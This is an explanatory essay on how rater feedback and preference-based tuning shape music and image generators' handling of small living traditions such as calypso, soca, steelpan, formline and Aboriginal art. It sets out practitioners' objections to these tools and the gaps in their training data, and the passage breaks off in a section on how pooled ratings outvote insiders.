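# Whose feedback should shape generative models of small living cultural traditions

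## What is a small living tradition, and how does feedback shape a generative model?

A generative model of music or images turns a written request into a song or a picture. Its developer first trains it on a very large stock of existing works and then often adjusts it with feedback, meaning people's recorded judgements of which outputs are better. These people are called raters, and their taste influences what the model produces. Raters are harder to choose when the request is for an art form that a small community made and still practises.

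If someone types "calypso about rising prices" into Udio, a commercial music generator, each click on "Create" produces two new songs, according to Udio's *Credits and credit limits*. The person might play both, keep the one with the catchier chorus and delete the other. The service may do nothing with that choice, or it may store it as a training example. After enough such examples, the next person who asks for a calypso gets something closer to what earlier users kept. The developer could instead have played the two songs to a calypsonian (a singer of calypso), to a Trinidadian who follows the form every Carnival, to a paid worker on a rating platform in another country, or to a record company. The calypsonian might reject both songs, and there is little reason to expect all of these listeners to agree.

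### Calypso, soca, steelpan and Indigenous craft

Calypso is a sung form from Trinidad, about two centuries old, with roots in West African music. Its songs comment on public life. Pennelope Beckles, the leader of Trinidad and Tobago's opposition, traces the name to "kaiso", a West African word for expressing oneself or making a point, and likens the calypsonian to the griot, the West African storyteller who spoke truth to power. She made this case while demanding an apology from the prime minister, Kamla Persad-Bissessar, for calling calypsos "hateful diatribes" and calypsonians "political stooges", the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian reported during Carnival 2026. The dispute shows a risk in using ratings as feedback, since a listener may dislike a calypso because its criticism is effective.

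Soca grew out of calypso in the early 1970s, when Trinidadian musicians mixed it with Indo-Caribbean music, funk and soul. It is faster than calypso and made for dancing, and it is the main sound of Carnival today.

The steelpan is a tuned steel drum. WBGO's *Trinidad's Steelpan Players Turn Trash Into Something Beautiful* recounts how young people from poor neighbourhoods such as Laventille developed it in the late 1930s by heating discarded oil drums in bonfires and hammering the surface until it gave the notes of a scale. The players, called pannists, form bands of a dozen to about 120 people, with different pans taking the parts of different orchestral instruments. Each band develops its tune in a panyard, a rehearsal space where the neighbourhood also eats, drinks and dances. In the mid-2010s, about 70 bands were entering Panorama, the national contest.

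Respectable Trinidadians were slow to accept the steelpan. Kim Johnson, the director of Trinidad's Carnival Institute, told NPR in a report carried by WBGO that the post-war middle class regarded pan players as criminals and that judges gave band members longer sentences. The state made the pan its national instrument in July 2024 and has since put it on the coat of arms in place of Columbus's three ships, Africanews reports. Trinidadians surveyed in 1948 would probably have rated the pan poorly, so living in Trinidad was never enough to make someone a good judge of it.

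Indigenous craft includes visual art such as formline and Australian Aboriginal painting. Formline is the design system of the Haida, Tlingit, Tsimshian and neighbouring peoples on the Pacific coast of Alaska and British Columbia. Artists use continuous lines that swell and taper, with rounded ovals and U-shapes between them, to depict animals and ancestors on poles, boxes and blankets. Many of the crests belong to a particular clan or house. Aboriginal painting has many regional styles, including the dot paintings of the Western Desert and the cross-hatched bark paintings of Arnhem Land. Much of it depicts ancestral stories tied to particular land, and only particular people have the right to paint a given story.

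All of these are living traditions because their practitioners still make, teach and change the work. They differ from rock or pop partly in their number of practitioners, which limits the choice of raters. Seventy steel bands, each with between 12 and 120 players, have room for at most about 8,400 pannists. With so few practitioners, there are also few recordings and images compared with what a general model is trained on. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a music generator on more than 100 million songs.

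Small traditions also tend to have custodians, people the community entrusts with a song, a story or a design. Practitioners earn part of their living from performances, commissions and sales, and a generator can imitate what they sell at almost no cost. There may also be rules about who can use what, and these differ a good deal between traditions. Anyone may write a calypso about rising prices, but a carver needs permission to use another clan's crest. An argument about permission that holds for formline therefore does not necessarily hold for soca. Nor can we use findings about what soca audiences enjoy to decide who may approve a crest.

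### From a choice to a changed model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the standard procedure for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in language models in four steps. Music developers use the same procedure. The steps below use the calypso request as an example.

1. Raters compare outputs. They hear two or more songs made for the same request and pick or rank them. The records of their choices are preference data.
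2. The developer combines the judgements, for instance by majority vote where several raters heard the same pair.
3. The developer fits a reward model, a second model that predicts how raters would score any new output.
4. The developer tunes the generator. It produces songs, the reward model scores them, and each round of training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. A penalty usually keeps the generator from drifting too far from where it started.

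Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular shortcut that trains the generator on the preferred and rejected outputs themselves. Coyne notes that this skips the last two steps.

For the reward model, developers typically use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, as *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025), a survey of the field, explains:

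P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of songs A and B, and exp is the exponential function. The chance that a rater prefers A depends only on how far A's score is above B's. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 88% when A leads by two. To fit the reward model, the developer starts from the recorded choices and adjusts the model until its predicted chances match them as closely as possible. If 60 of 100 raters chose song A, the best-fitting lead is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41.

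Each song gets a single score for all listeners. If sixty newcomers outvote forty calypsonians, their preferred song leads by 0.41, the same as if a hundred similar listeners had split the same way because they were unsure. Pooling, which merges all raters' judgements into one data set and one reward model, therefore starts to matter for a minority.

The formula also uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. A reward model fitted this way can learn that one song beats another but cannot record that both are bad. People do want to give that answer. *Music Arena* (2025) describes a public website where visitors type a request, hear tracks from two rival systems and vote for A, B, a tie or "both bad". When Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TuneJury*, trained an open reward model partly on those votes, they kept the ties and dropped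 the "both bad" results. That is a sensible way to clean data for this formula, but it would also remove the vote of a calypsonian who heard two songs and recognised neither as calypso.

The closest published match to the Udio example is *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024), an older system from Google DeepMind. Users of a public test site were given two 20-second clips for each request and could award a trophy to one. The researchers counted only users who had played both clips, and collected 300,000 choices. They fitted the reward model to 285,000 of these in 10,000 steps of 32 pairs each, so training used each choice about once. A single choice therefore had almost no effect, but the combined effect was large. In a separate listening test, raters preferred the tuned generator to the original in 74% of the comparisons that had a winner.

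Cideron and colleagues then examined what the users had been responding to. Removing the written request from the reward model's input hardly changed its accuracy. An automatic measure of how well a clip matched the request identified the preferred clip 51.6% of the time, barely better than chance. Users seem to have chosen the clip they liked, with little regard for whether it matched their request. If the same is true of calypso requests, a user's choice between two songs about rising prices provides information about catchiness and almost none about calypso. This conclusion is uncertain because the requests covered every kind of music, and both clips in a pair may often have matched about equally well. The automatic measure may also be a poor judge of match, especially for calypso.

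More recent protocols separate the two questions. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) has raters judge how well a clip follows the request separately from how good it is as music, so a clip may win on one and lose on the other. Separating them helps only if the rater knows what a calypso should sound like.

### Training, evaluation and filtering

Developers use feedback to filter training material, to change the generator, and to evaluate the finished system. The *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026) describes all three uses. The developers first trained a reward model to predict ratings of musical quality and used it to rank their recordings within each genre. They discarded the bottom 1% and reserved the top 10%, plus some hand-picked extras, for the final stage of the initial training. Later they used the same quality scores to tune the generator's output. For evaluation, 50 people with experience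 creating or producing music compared songs from Qwen-Music and its competitors without knowing which system had made each song.

Mistakes at these three points have different effects. A bad evaluation misinforms the developer but doesn't change the model. Bad training feedback pushes the output in the wrong direction. Bad filtering removes examples before the model has learned from them, so later raters can only choose among the songs the model can still make. Qwen-Music ranks songs within each genre, which keeps a small genre from being removed entirely. But the reward model's scores still determine which calypsos count as the best tenth, and a witty song in a rough live recording could easily rank near the bottom.

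Evaluations can also miss small traditions. Qwen-Music's listening results cover eight genres, from electronic music to rock. None is specifically Caribbean, though some may include Caribbean music. Cideron and colleagues tested MusicRL on 101 requests that they describe as a balanced range of genres. The list includes reggae, ska, samba, cumbia and a Bollywood dance, but no calypso, soca or steelpan, so a model could get worse at all three without any change in its test results.

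Developers increasingly use automatic scores in place of human feedback. *MR-FlowDPO* (2025) collected 32,000 pairs that humans had judged, and found that training on them gave no better results than training on pairs chosen by automatic scorers. For mainstream music, that is a good reason not to pay for human judgments. It is weak evidence about calypso, because the breakdown by genre covers only genres that appear often in the test set. Scores can also rise without the music improving. Kim and colleagues used one fixed score to pick the best of several outputs, to steer a song during generation and to train a generator further, and in some of these trials other measures of quality fell as the score rose.

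Feedback also differs in how deliberately people give it. A trophy or a thumbs-up is an explicit rating because the person knows that they are judging. Google says in its *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, a site where people try out its models, that thumbs, written comments and preference votes help to develop its machine learning. Clicks, plays and downloads are implicit signals, which are plentiful but hard to interpret. Someone may replay a fake calypso because it is good or because it is funny. Suno, a rival of Udio, reserves the right to train its models on users' prompts, uploads and generated songs, according to *AI Model Training on User Content*, a page about Suno's privacy policy on the archive ConductAtlas. The clause quoted there, from the version of 23 June 2026, also covers "User Activity Information", a term that Suno's *Cookie Policy* applies to data generated by its cookies.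 That wording could include plays and skips, but it does not establish that Suno turns them into preference data.

### What developers disclose about their raters

Published descriptions of music generators cover the models in detail but include very little about the people whose feedback shapes them. WanSong, a song generator from Alibaba, is typical. In *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe training separate reward models on human judgements of musicality, accuracy of the sung lyrics and fit with the request.

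| Generator | Who judged | What the developers disclose about them |
|---|---|---|
| MusicRL (Cideron and colleagues) | Users of a test site, for training | They used the site and played both clips |
| MusicRL (Cideron and colleagues) | Selected raters, for evaluation | More than six years of listening to varied styles; fluent written English |
| StepAudio 3 Music (Feng and colleagues) | "Music annotation experts", for about 2,000 training pairs | No number, country or musical tradition in the account of the training |
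| Qwen-Music (*Qwen-Music Technical Report*) | 50 professionals, for evaluation | Experience of creating or producing music |
| WanSong (Chen and colleagues) | Annotators of preference pairs and of 80,000 songs | Nothing |

None of these descriptions shows whether any rater could tell a calypso from a soca. Being an "expert" or "professional" qualifies a rater to hear a muddy mix or a clumsy chord change, but it doesn't help them judge whether a verse about the price of flour has the bite that a Trinidadian audience would expect.

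The open data sets include a little more detail about their raters. Of the roughly 21,800 pairs that Kim and colleagues pooled for TuneJury, 83% came from crowdworkers, 14% from professional musicians and 3% from visitors to Music Arena. These categories describe how people came to be raters but don't specify which music they grew up with or play.

Commercial services publish less. Suno's *Introducing v6* (2026), the release notes for its current models, promises polished music "across every genre and style" and doesn't mention raters. Release notes are an unlikely place for such details, so the omission proves little on its own. *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suno developed the models with the music companies Warner Music, BMG and Believe.

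Developers also tune image generators on human preferences, and Cideron and colleagues cite examples from 2023. A request for a formline raven can therefore pass through the same four steps as a request for a calypso. The music reports don't show how much image developers disclose about their raters. The stakes also differ, because a rater who picks the more attractive of two ravens may be approving a crest that belongs to a particular clan, and the picture may not show that it does.

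## What have communities objected to, and what have some accepted?

Practitioners have raised five kinds of objection to generative AI: use without permission, inaccuracy, lost income, loss of human authorship, and exposure of restricted designs. They have argued, for example, about whether a machine-made song may enter a competition, but they have rarely mentioned raters. Better ratings could reduce inaccuracy but would do little about most of the other objections. They could also make lost income worse, because more convincing imitations compete more strongly with practitioners' own work.

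Practitioners of the same art form also disagree. Some calypso and soca artists already work with generative models, while others reject them entirely.

### St Vincent's plan to limit AI in carnival music

The Carnival Development Corporation (CDC) runs Vincy Mas, the summer carnival of St Vincent and the Grenadines. On 17 June 2026 its chairman, Ricardo "Ricky" Adams, told a press conference that the CDC had found AI-generated songs among the year's releases and was drafting a policy to limit them (iWitness News, 2026). Adams did not want a ban. He said that AI could help artists refine a song but "cannot become your creative juice". His larger worry was that the people of the southern Caribbean, where pan, soca and mas (carnival masquerade and its costumes) began, would end up as consumers of music made elsewhere.

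Reports differ on how sure the CDC was that AI had created some of the songs. ANN SVG (2026) quotes Adams as saying that "from all research, we know" it had, while St. Vincent Times' *CDC developing policy to limit use of (AI) in music competitions* (2026) calls the songs "heavily suspected". None of the three reports names a song or explains how the CDC checked. The CDC does not appear to have introduced a rule by early December 2026. It has some reason to hurry, because 2027 is the 50th anniversary of the carnival's move to June and July.

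Guevara Leacock (2026), a Vincentian lawyer, replied within days in an opinion piece. He shared the CDC's aim but thought the policy would be much harder to write than Adams had made it sound. Using AI to polish a vocal is different from typing a sentence and getting back a finished song, but many uses fall between the two, and artists need to know which ones are allowed. He also worried that, because many detection tools are unreliable, a young calypsonian who wrote every word could be falsely accused and disqualified with no way to prove the work was their own. Richer artists could afford AI tools whose output is harder to detect, so the penalties would fall mostly on poorer ones.

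Leacock considered ownership the deeper problem. Copyright in St Vincent, as in most countries, protects work by humans. A generated song may therefore belong to nobody, or the foreign company that runs the generator may hold the rights. He wanted the CDC to teach artists to register and protect their work, as well as tell them what they may not do.

Better ratings would make a limit harder to enforce. A judge who knows calypso can often recognise a clumsy imitation, but would have fewer clues if the generator had been trained on calypsonians' ratings.

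St Vincent's Department of Culture has encouraged young artists to use AI. In August 2026 it offered them a workshop on AI as a creative tool, according to NBC Radio SVG's *Renowned local filmmaker and visual artist to lead AI Creative Workshop* (2026). This is compatible with the position of Adams, who also accepts AI as an aid.

In Barbados, two sets of competition rules restrict reused or copied songs but do not mention AI. The National Cultural Foundation's *PIC-O-DE-CROP Competition 2026 Rules* (2026) require every calypso to be original, meaning that nobody has performed it in an earlier competition. The foundation's soca rules, *PARTY MONARCH COMPETITION RULES 2026* (2026), also forbid copying or excerpting other songs. A newly generated calypso would probably count as original, but finalists must name the composer on the lyric sheet, and it is unclear whom they would name.

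A stricter rule in the British Virgin Islands requires a calypso to be the singer's "own composition" and new to the public. Virgin Islands News Online's *Eklund Z. Adams disqualified* (2025) reports that organisers disqualified three calypsonians under this rule in 2025, including the winner. The wording leaves unclear whether a song made by prompting an AI model counts as the singer's own.

### Montserrat's calypsonians disagree

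On 8 August 2026, the radio station ZJB in Montserrat, a British territory with a few thousand residents, hosted an on-air discussion about AI with calypso writers, producers and broadcasters. They reached no common position, according to Discover Montserrat's *AI Is Not Calypso’s Biggest Problem, ZJB Panel Warns* (2026).

Herman "Cupid" Francis, a veteran calypsonian and songwriter, said that his pleasure comes from working an idea into a finished song, and that telling a machine what he wants "makes me no longer a writer". His objection applies however good the machine's calypso is, because he would not have written it.

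Eddie "Prince" Duberry, a musician and producer, uses AI-generated music as a starting point. He downloads the stems (separate recordings of each part), moves them into other software, and adds percussion, instruments and human voices to get a more authentic Caribbean sound. Duberry is confident that no AI will ever match his creative ability, and he sees no reason for competitions to treat generated songs differently. Since calypsonians may already sing what someone else wrote, he asks, "what does it matter if that song came from ChatGPT or Suno AI?"

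Where the rules allow hired songwriters, this is a good argument against punishing a singer merely for not having written the song, but a weaker argument that nothing is lost by using a generator. A hired songwriter earns a fee, gets better with practice and may teach someone else. If singers use a generator instead, the money goes to a technology company and the island may end up with fewer people who can write a calypso.

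Francis would leave music for entertainment alone but thought scored competitions needed some rules. By the end of the programme he saw no immediate need to change the judging criteria and preferred to monitor the technology. The broadcaster Mike Jarvis wanted to re-examine the whole framework, including disclosure and credit. He recalled that Montserratians had already argued over who owns recordings made at festival competitions, and said AI would complicate this because it can imitate a voice or a style without revealing its source.

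Joel "Bluff" Watts, a producer, made the only complaint about accuracy. He said generators often produce poor calypso and soca because the music changes quickly and the training data contain too little of it. Musicians who ask for either tend to get generic "tropical" music or something like much older calypso. But he thought AI could help a small island reach listeners abroad. He worried more about royalties, distribution and the state of the art form, saying that Montserrat's music had "become its own AI" because it had stopped evolving.

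Watts's two complaints make it harder to choose raters. Montserratians could easily steer a generator away from generic tropical music. But if they rewarded whatever sounded most familiar, they would teach it the same dated style he criticises in their music. To satisfy Watts, a developer would need raters who know calypso well and welcome changes to it.

### AI soca and its listeners

In November 2025, the music producer Kenny Phillips made a song with AI while he was a guest on a Trinidadian radio show. The host, a DJ called Desmond Peters, opposed AI production because of what it might do to Trinidad's culture and competitions, but Phillips was unconcerned. When a caller asked for a song about living in Moruga, on Trinidad's south coast, and fishing off Venezuela, Phillips gave the request to Suno. Within ten minutes the station was playing two versions, according to *WACK Radio 90.1 FM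 Discussion*, a post on the soca blog Sokah2Soca.

The song was released as "Moruga Fisherman". Sokah2Soca's *World Premiere Alert* (2025) lists "AiMrPhillipppeee" as the writer and performer, "Ai Music Generator" as the producer, and the invented artist and the station in the copyright line. Although the release is a joke, the blog seriously asked who gets paid if such a song earns money, and called on COTT, Trinidad and Tobago's royalty-collecting society, to address the question.

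Phillips was relaxed because he has a well-known style and years of production knowledge that AI programs have yet to learn. His security therefore depends partly on the programs lacking that knowledge, and if a developer paid him to rate soca, his ratings would help them learn it.

Steven Williams, a technology consultant in Barbados, had been more impressed by what generators could do. In *The missing conversation* (2025), he describes generating a soca song from a simple prompt in under a minute, about a year before the regional arts festival CARIFESTA XV. He thought its vocal melodies could have come from any fete, or party. Watts was still hearing generic tropical music two years later, when the tools had presumably improved. Williams and Watts may have used different generators and prompts, so their comments can't be compared fairly. Still, a producer would probably notice faults that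 a technologist misses, and rate the same song differently.

Williams also reports that a creative in the audience at a CARIFESTA symposium in August 2025 asked how artists could combat AI. Williams complained that the region had not even started a serious conversation with its artists. That was a little harsh, since UNDP's *Blending Art with Artificial Intelligence in the Caribbean* (2025) had described a symposium on the subject that June, with Barbadian officials on a panel. But he was right that CARICOM, the Caribbean's regional bloc, had not announced a policy.

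Some listeners have welcomed AI soca. "Melissa I'm Drunk and Outside", credited to ilDendy and Diamo Productions, began as a playful experiment and spread widely online, according to Sokah2Soca's *AI Soca, "Melissa I'm Drunk and Outside," and the Future*. The blog gives no play counts, so the song's popularity is hard to judge. It says that listeners "embraced" the song because they found it catchy, funny or intriguing. A developer that counted every share as approval would therefore mistake some of the jokes for praise.

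The same post quotes Nerukhi, a critic who writes for Kaiso Dial. Nerukhi mainly criticized AI advertising for arts events, which quickly becomes repetitive and starts to look like fast-food promotion. Sokah2Soca disclosed that it had used AI for the post's main image and some of the editing.

A Jamaican case shows that acceptance can depend on which part of the work a person does. Carolyn Wellington, who writes songs as Kerro Lux, uses AI to turn her compositions into recordings, and hopes these will lead to work with singers and musicians. Jamaica Observer's *Kerro Lux embraces AI while keeping the songwriter at the heart* (2026) presents her as neither a calypsonian nor a soca artist, so her case is only a comparison. Wellington still writes the songs herself, which is the part Francis refuses to give up. A session singer who used to record songwriters' demos might be less enthusiastic,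 because AI could replace that work.

### Carnival images and costume design

Artists in Trinidad have applied AI to Carnival images since at least 2022. Mendes-Franco (2022) wrote in *Self-taught Trinidadian photographer Jason C. Audain pushes boundaries* that Audain, known for his pictures of traditional Carnival characters, had attracted interest with AI-enhanced versions on Instagram. He chose to alter images in his own line of work, so his case has little in common with a stranger generating Carnival characters from a prompt.

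Fazal Ali, the president of the Trinidadian science institute NIHERST, has a detailed proposal for using AI and a robot to make the frames that wire-benders build to support mas costumes. Designers would interview masqueraders and feed their tastes into an AI system, which would produce hundreds of images and mood boards. Software would turn the chosen design into a three-dimensional structure, and a robot would bend the wire. Ali presents this as a way to preserve the craft, with accredited courses and new exports. But the design would be guided by the tastes of masqueraders, who are customers. Ali wants wire-benders' knowledge protected and used, but does not say whether they could reject a frame that a customer likes.

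People easily combine different objections, as a dispute in Belize shows. In July 2025 the Miss Universe Belize committee published three sketches for the national costume. *Miss Universe Belize faces fresh costume controversy* (Belize Live News, 2025) reports complaints that none included a national symbol such as the keel-billed toucan. Many critics also suspected that AI had drawn the sketches, though this was unproven. Leaving out the toucan would have been a fault even if a local artist had drawn them, and adding one would not have satisfied people who wanted a local artist to have the job.

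### Formline and Aboriginal art

Indigenous artists' objections focus more on permission. The Nuu-chah-nulth are a group of First Nations on the west coast of Vancouver Island. In June 2026, two Nuu-chah-nulth sisters who draw formline, Koyah and Bayja Morgan-Banke, spoke about AI to their regional newspaper, Ha-Shilth-Sa (*Nuu-chah-nulth artists speak out against AI-generated art and fashion models*, 2026). They spoke as individual artists, and the story reports no decision by any First Nation.

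Koyah, who is 20, called the output of free image generators "formline vomit", explaining that art should come from a person and that AI removes the light and joy. She also accused AI tools of "basically stealing" from Indigenous creators, and wanted artists to receive compensation when a tool replicates their work. But she studies neuroscience and finds AI exciting for data analysis.

Bayja, 24, is an illustrator at Indigenous Marketing Solutions, which never sends clients AI work, even as a draft. She said that AI takes jobs from an already small pool, and that hiding its use should be illegal. She also worried that children would miss "a whole learning curve". Bayja taught Koyah to draw formline, so her concern is practical. A living tradition needs people who go through the training that a generator lets them skip.

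In Australia, the Pitjantjatjara artist Sally Scales has argued that AI images drawing on First Nations art weaken artists' control over their work and its cultural meaning. EconoTimes' *Australian Artist Warns AI Could Undermine First Nations Artists’ Control* (2026) summarises her comments, which The Guardian reported on 1 November. The Guardian also searched Temu, Shein and Amazon and found products with Aboriginal-style designs, most of them without an artist's name. It did not identify any as AI-generated, so the search does not show how many of the designs were made with AI.

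Imitation was a problem before image generators. EconoTimes cites an estimate by Australia's Productivity Commission that sales of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander art and crafts were at least A$250 million in 2019–20. Buyers spent up to A$54 million that year on Indigenous-style products by non-Indigenous makers. AI makes such products cheaper to design, but nobody has yet measured how much income Indigenous artists lose as a result.

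EconoTimes also reports on a July 2025 survey of more than 890 visual artists by NAVA, an Australian arts body. Over 80% thought AI threatened their income, their practice and their moral rights, which include the right to be credited. About 73% supported compensation for the use of their work in training. The figures cover visual artists in general, and First Nations artists may weigh these issues differently.

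Permission can matter even when no art style is involved. Native News Online's *Indigenous artist Donita Large speaks out* describes a news report in Canada that replaced a living artist's likeness with an AI-generated one without her knowledge or consent. Some Indigenous communities have agreed to work with AI. The Yawanawa of the Brazilian Amazon, for example, collaborated with a digital artist.

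### Which objections could better ratings answer?

Suppose that a developer replaced its usual raters with respected practitioners. The table shows what this would probably do for each objection.

| Objection | Example | Likely effect of better ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Use without permission | A generator imitates formline without asking or paying the artists | None |
| Inaccuracy | A request for calypso returns generic "tropical" music | Improvement, if the model can produce something better |
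| Lost income | A business generates a design it would have commissioned | Probably worse |
| Loss of human authorship | A songwriter feels that prompting is not writing | None |
| Exposure of restricted designs | A generated raven carries a clan's crest | Some protection, with new risks |

Better ratings could help most with complaints about inaccuracy. A soca producer could hear that a rhythm is years out of date, and a Belizean could notice the missing toucan. But if Watts is right that generators were trained on too little recent soca, raters may have to choose between two songs that are both wrong, and their choices won't add the missing recordings to the training data.

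Greater accuracy can also cost practitioners money. Suppose a Caribbean hotel wants thirty seconds of soca for an advertisement. A local producer charges $500 and a generator costs $10, so the hotel will hire the producer only if it thinks the human version is worth at least $490 more. It may well think so while the generator's version sounds only vaguely tropical. If local raters then help train the generator to sound like this year's soca, the difference in quality shrinks and the producer may lose the job.

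A better generator would help some practitioners. It would save Duberry time, because he currently has to repair generated stems before they sound Caribbean. Any percussionists and singers he pays to do those repairs might lose work. A developer could replace some of that income by paying practitioners for their ratings, but probably only for the few it chose.

The loss should be smaller where buyers want a particular maker. A collector looking for a painting by Sally Scales does not want an imitation, and Bayja Morgan-Banke hopes that AI will make real artwork more valuable. But buyers can only pay extra for human work if they can recognise it, and more accurate AI output makes that harder. Labels could help, though a voluntary label will not stop a seller who wants to deceive. In July 2026 the record industry bodies IFPI and RIAA and six other groups launched a voluntary labelling scheme,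 according to Jamaica Observer's *Music industry launches AI-generated content labels* (2026). Canada's national AI strategy, published that June, promises work on watermarks, Ha-Shilth-Sa reports.

Streaming services and chart compilers can also limit the competition directly. Tidal, where AI music makes up more than 43% of recent uploads, will begin removing wholly AI-generated tracks on 9 December 2026. It is due to remove about 29 million by early 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Tidal To Block up to 85,000 Songs Daily* (2026). Australia's recorded music industry announced in August that it would bar such tracks from its official charts (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts*). Both rules apply to "wholly" AI-generated music, so they would probably exclude "Moruga Fisherman" and allow Duberry's reworked stems, which is close to the line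 Adams wanted to draw. They mostly do not address Leacock's grey area.

Asking Francis to rate outputs would not address his objection, which is to being left out of the writing. It might even make matters worse, because picking the better of two generated songs is further from composing than writing a prompt is. Ratings would not satisfy the Winnipeg Free Press columnist Niigaan Sinclair either. In *AI poses threat to Indigenous culture, knowledge, creativity* (2026), he considers AI basically theft because it uses people's ideas and creations without their consent. A few practitioners who agree to rate outputs do not give consent for everyone whose work trained the model, though a developer might advertise their participation as if they did.

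Restricted designs are harder to classify. Some communities limit who may see a design as well as who may use it. A rater from the right family could recognise and reject such a design, but only after the developer had generated the picture and shown it to someone. If the developer also asks for a reason, it acquires a written description of something the custodians wanted to keep private. And a rejection only makes the model less likely to produce the design, while the community may want it never to appear.

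## Why do general-purpose models get small traditions wrong?

The Montserratian producer Joel Watts blamed generic "tropical" calypso on a shortage of training data, which is probably part of the problem. But even if a developer added thousands of calypso recordings, the generator could still rarely produce good calypso, because most of the people who rate its songs prefer something else. Tuning on their ratings can make nearly all of its songs match that preference, even though the preference is mild.

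### Too little music to learn from

*Missing Melodies* (Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury, 2024) surveyed 152 papers that introduced music data sets for AI research. The data sets contained more than a million hours of music, of which 20.7% was pop, 17% rock and 2.1% folk. Music from the Global South, which here means Africa, Latin America, Oceania, the Middle East and South and Central Asia, made up 14.6%. The researchers found more than 6,000 hours of European music and less than 28 hours of African music.

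The regional figures add up to only about 11,500 hours, so they are weaker evidence than the headline total suggests. They also don't measure calypso specifically. None of the nine regions is the Caribbean, and the genre list includes "Reggae & Soul" but not calypso or soca. Commercial developers may train on a different mix.

*Music for All* (2025), a second study from the same group, puts the non-Western share at only 5.7% of hours. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier count, in which East Asia alone made up about a quarter of the hours sorted by region. The two studies probably classified music differently, so neither percentage is reliable as a precise figure. *Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation* (2026) still describes audio generators as limited by Western-centred training data.

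*Music for All* also tested adapters as a remedy. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains on one tradition while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. On Hindustani classical music, adapters improved one generator and made another worse. On Turkish makam, a system of melodic modes, the paper's introduction reports a 4% gain, but its main text reports no improvement. The judges were two avid listeners per genre, not musicians, and practitioners might have judged the output more harshly.

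Calypso could be easier for a generator to learn than makam, since it mostly uses the same scales as Western pop. An adapter might correct the rhythm and instruments with a modest number of recordings. The lyrics would be harder, because a good calypso about rising prices depends on what Trinidadians have been arguing about that month.

Solak, Grötschla and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of commercial music generators in *Bias beyond Borders*. For each of about 9,300 artists from 79 countries, they wrote a style description and new lyrics with the help of a language model, then gave these to Suno, Udio, Mureka and Riffusion. To compare the 73,000 resulting tracks with the artists' real recordings, they used an audio model to convert each track into a list of numbers and measured the distance between the generated and real sets.

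The generators usually came closest to the real music for Northern America and were furthest from it for Africa and southern Asia. On one version of the measure, Suno's distance from the real music was 6.6 for Northern America, 7.8 for Latin America and 12.4 for sub-Saharan Africa. The UN region that includes the Caribbean ranked seventh of 13, but a regional average could easily hide a bad result for calypso.

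Solak and colleagues also found the kind of drift that Watts described. For the six regional genres with the worst scores, they checked whether the output was closer to real examples of the genre or to real pop and rock. Mureka's output was closer to pop and rock for five of the six. The project's web page, also called *Bias beyond Borders*, has audio examples, including output from requests for soukous, a Congolese dance music built around guitars. Soukous is probably the nearest thing to soca among the genres with published results. The researchers picked examples that had gone wrong, so the page doesn't show how common the drift is. Suno has moved from version 4 to version 6 since the test and may now do better.

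Scarce training data doesn't explain all of these failures. Australian pub rock did badly, and so did opera, even though classical music makes up 13.5% of the hours in Mehta and colleagues' survey. Mehta and colleagues treat it as nearly self-evident that a model does better in styles with more training data, but they didn't measure this. Solak and colleagues couldn't measure it either, because all four companies sell closed systems.

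The measuring tools may have the same gaps as the generators. Solak and colleagues used several audio models, including PANNs. Mehta and colleagues found that guitar, piano or drums appear in about two-thirds of the clips used to train a version of PANNs, while sitar, tabla, accordion and bagpipes together appear in less than 3%. A tool trained on such a mix may not detect that a steelpan sounds wrong.

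Tests of music recognition support the same conclusion. *Universal Music Representations?* (2025) tried five large audio models on six collections of world music. Given only a few examples to learn from, they did no better than much smaller, simpler models, and their results dropped further on non-Western music. *UniVerse* (2026) tests audio-language models with 5,042 questions about folk music from more than 38 cultural and linguistic groups. Extra training on automatically generated material helped, but the models still missed fine acoustic detail. Recognising music is a different task from generating it, but a developer who used such a model to label or filter recordings would pass its mistakes on to the generator. Image generators also make mistakes with regional artefacts.

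Developers can add stereotypes of their own. The paper *ACE-Step* (2025), which introduced an open music generator, includes a reggae example with lyrics about warm sand, palm trees and "a paradise made for me and you", rather than hardships such as the price of flour. Lyrics are part of the request, so the example shows what somebody thought a reggae song should be about, not what the model had learned about reggae.

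### No published test on calypso, soca or steelpan

No one appears to have published a test of a music generator on calypso, soca or steelpan. Solak and colleagues report no results for any of them. *Who Gets Heard?* (2025), a paper on fairness in music AI, lists evaluating cultural representation in generated music as future work. The claims here about how generators handle these forms therefore rest on practitioners' remarks and results from other genres.

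Researchers have applied machine learning to the steelpan, but for other purposes. Hawley and Morrison (2021), in *ConvNets for Counting*, trained a model to find vibration patterns in high-speed video of the drums. Malloy (2023), in *The Art and Science of the Electroacoustic Steelpan*, built a collection of steelpan sounds and trained a pitch detector on it. The detector beat the best general-purpose detectors on the instrument. This is a small piece of evidence that pan needs its own data, though identifying a note is much easier than arranging eight minutes of music for a steel orchestra.

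Those arrangements are hard to collect. Belle reports in *The Language of Pan* that a Panorama performance may be the only time the public hears an arrangement, and that afterwards it may survive only on video. Many arrangers call out the notes instead of writing them down, and section leaders pass them on to the players. The band can take six weeks to build up eight minutes of music. A project at the University of the West Indies recorded and transcribed rehearsals of three sponsored bands, producing six scores.

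Missing scores matter most for models that compose in notation, the subject of about half the papers in Mehta and colleagues' survey. Suno and Udio produce audio, so a shortage of clear recordings would be the bigger problem for them. One band in the university's project had disbanded before the work began, so the team had to use less sophisticated recordings.

### How pooling outvotes insiders

Raters who know a tradition could catch some of these mistakes, but outsiders often can't. *Noise2Music* (2023), a paper on an earlier generator, warns that the generator's samples might sound "authentic" to people outside a community, because recognising the nuances takes trained ears or cultural knowledge.

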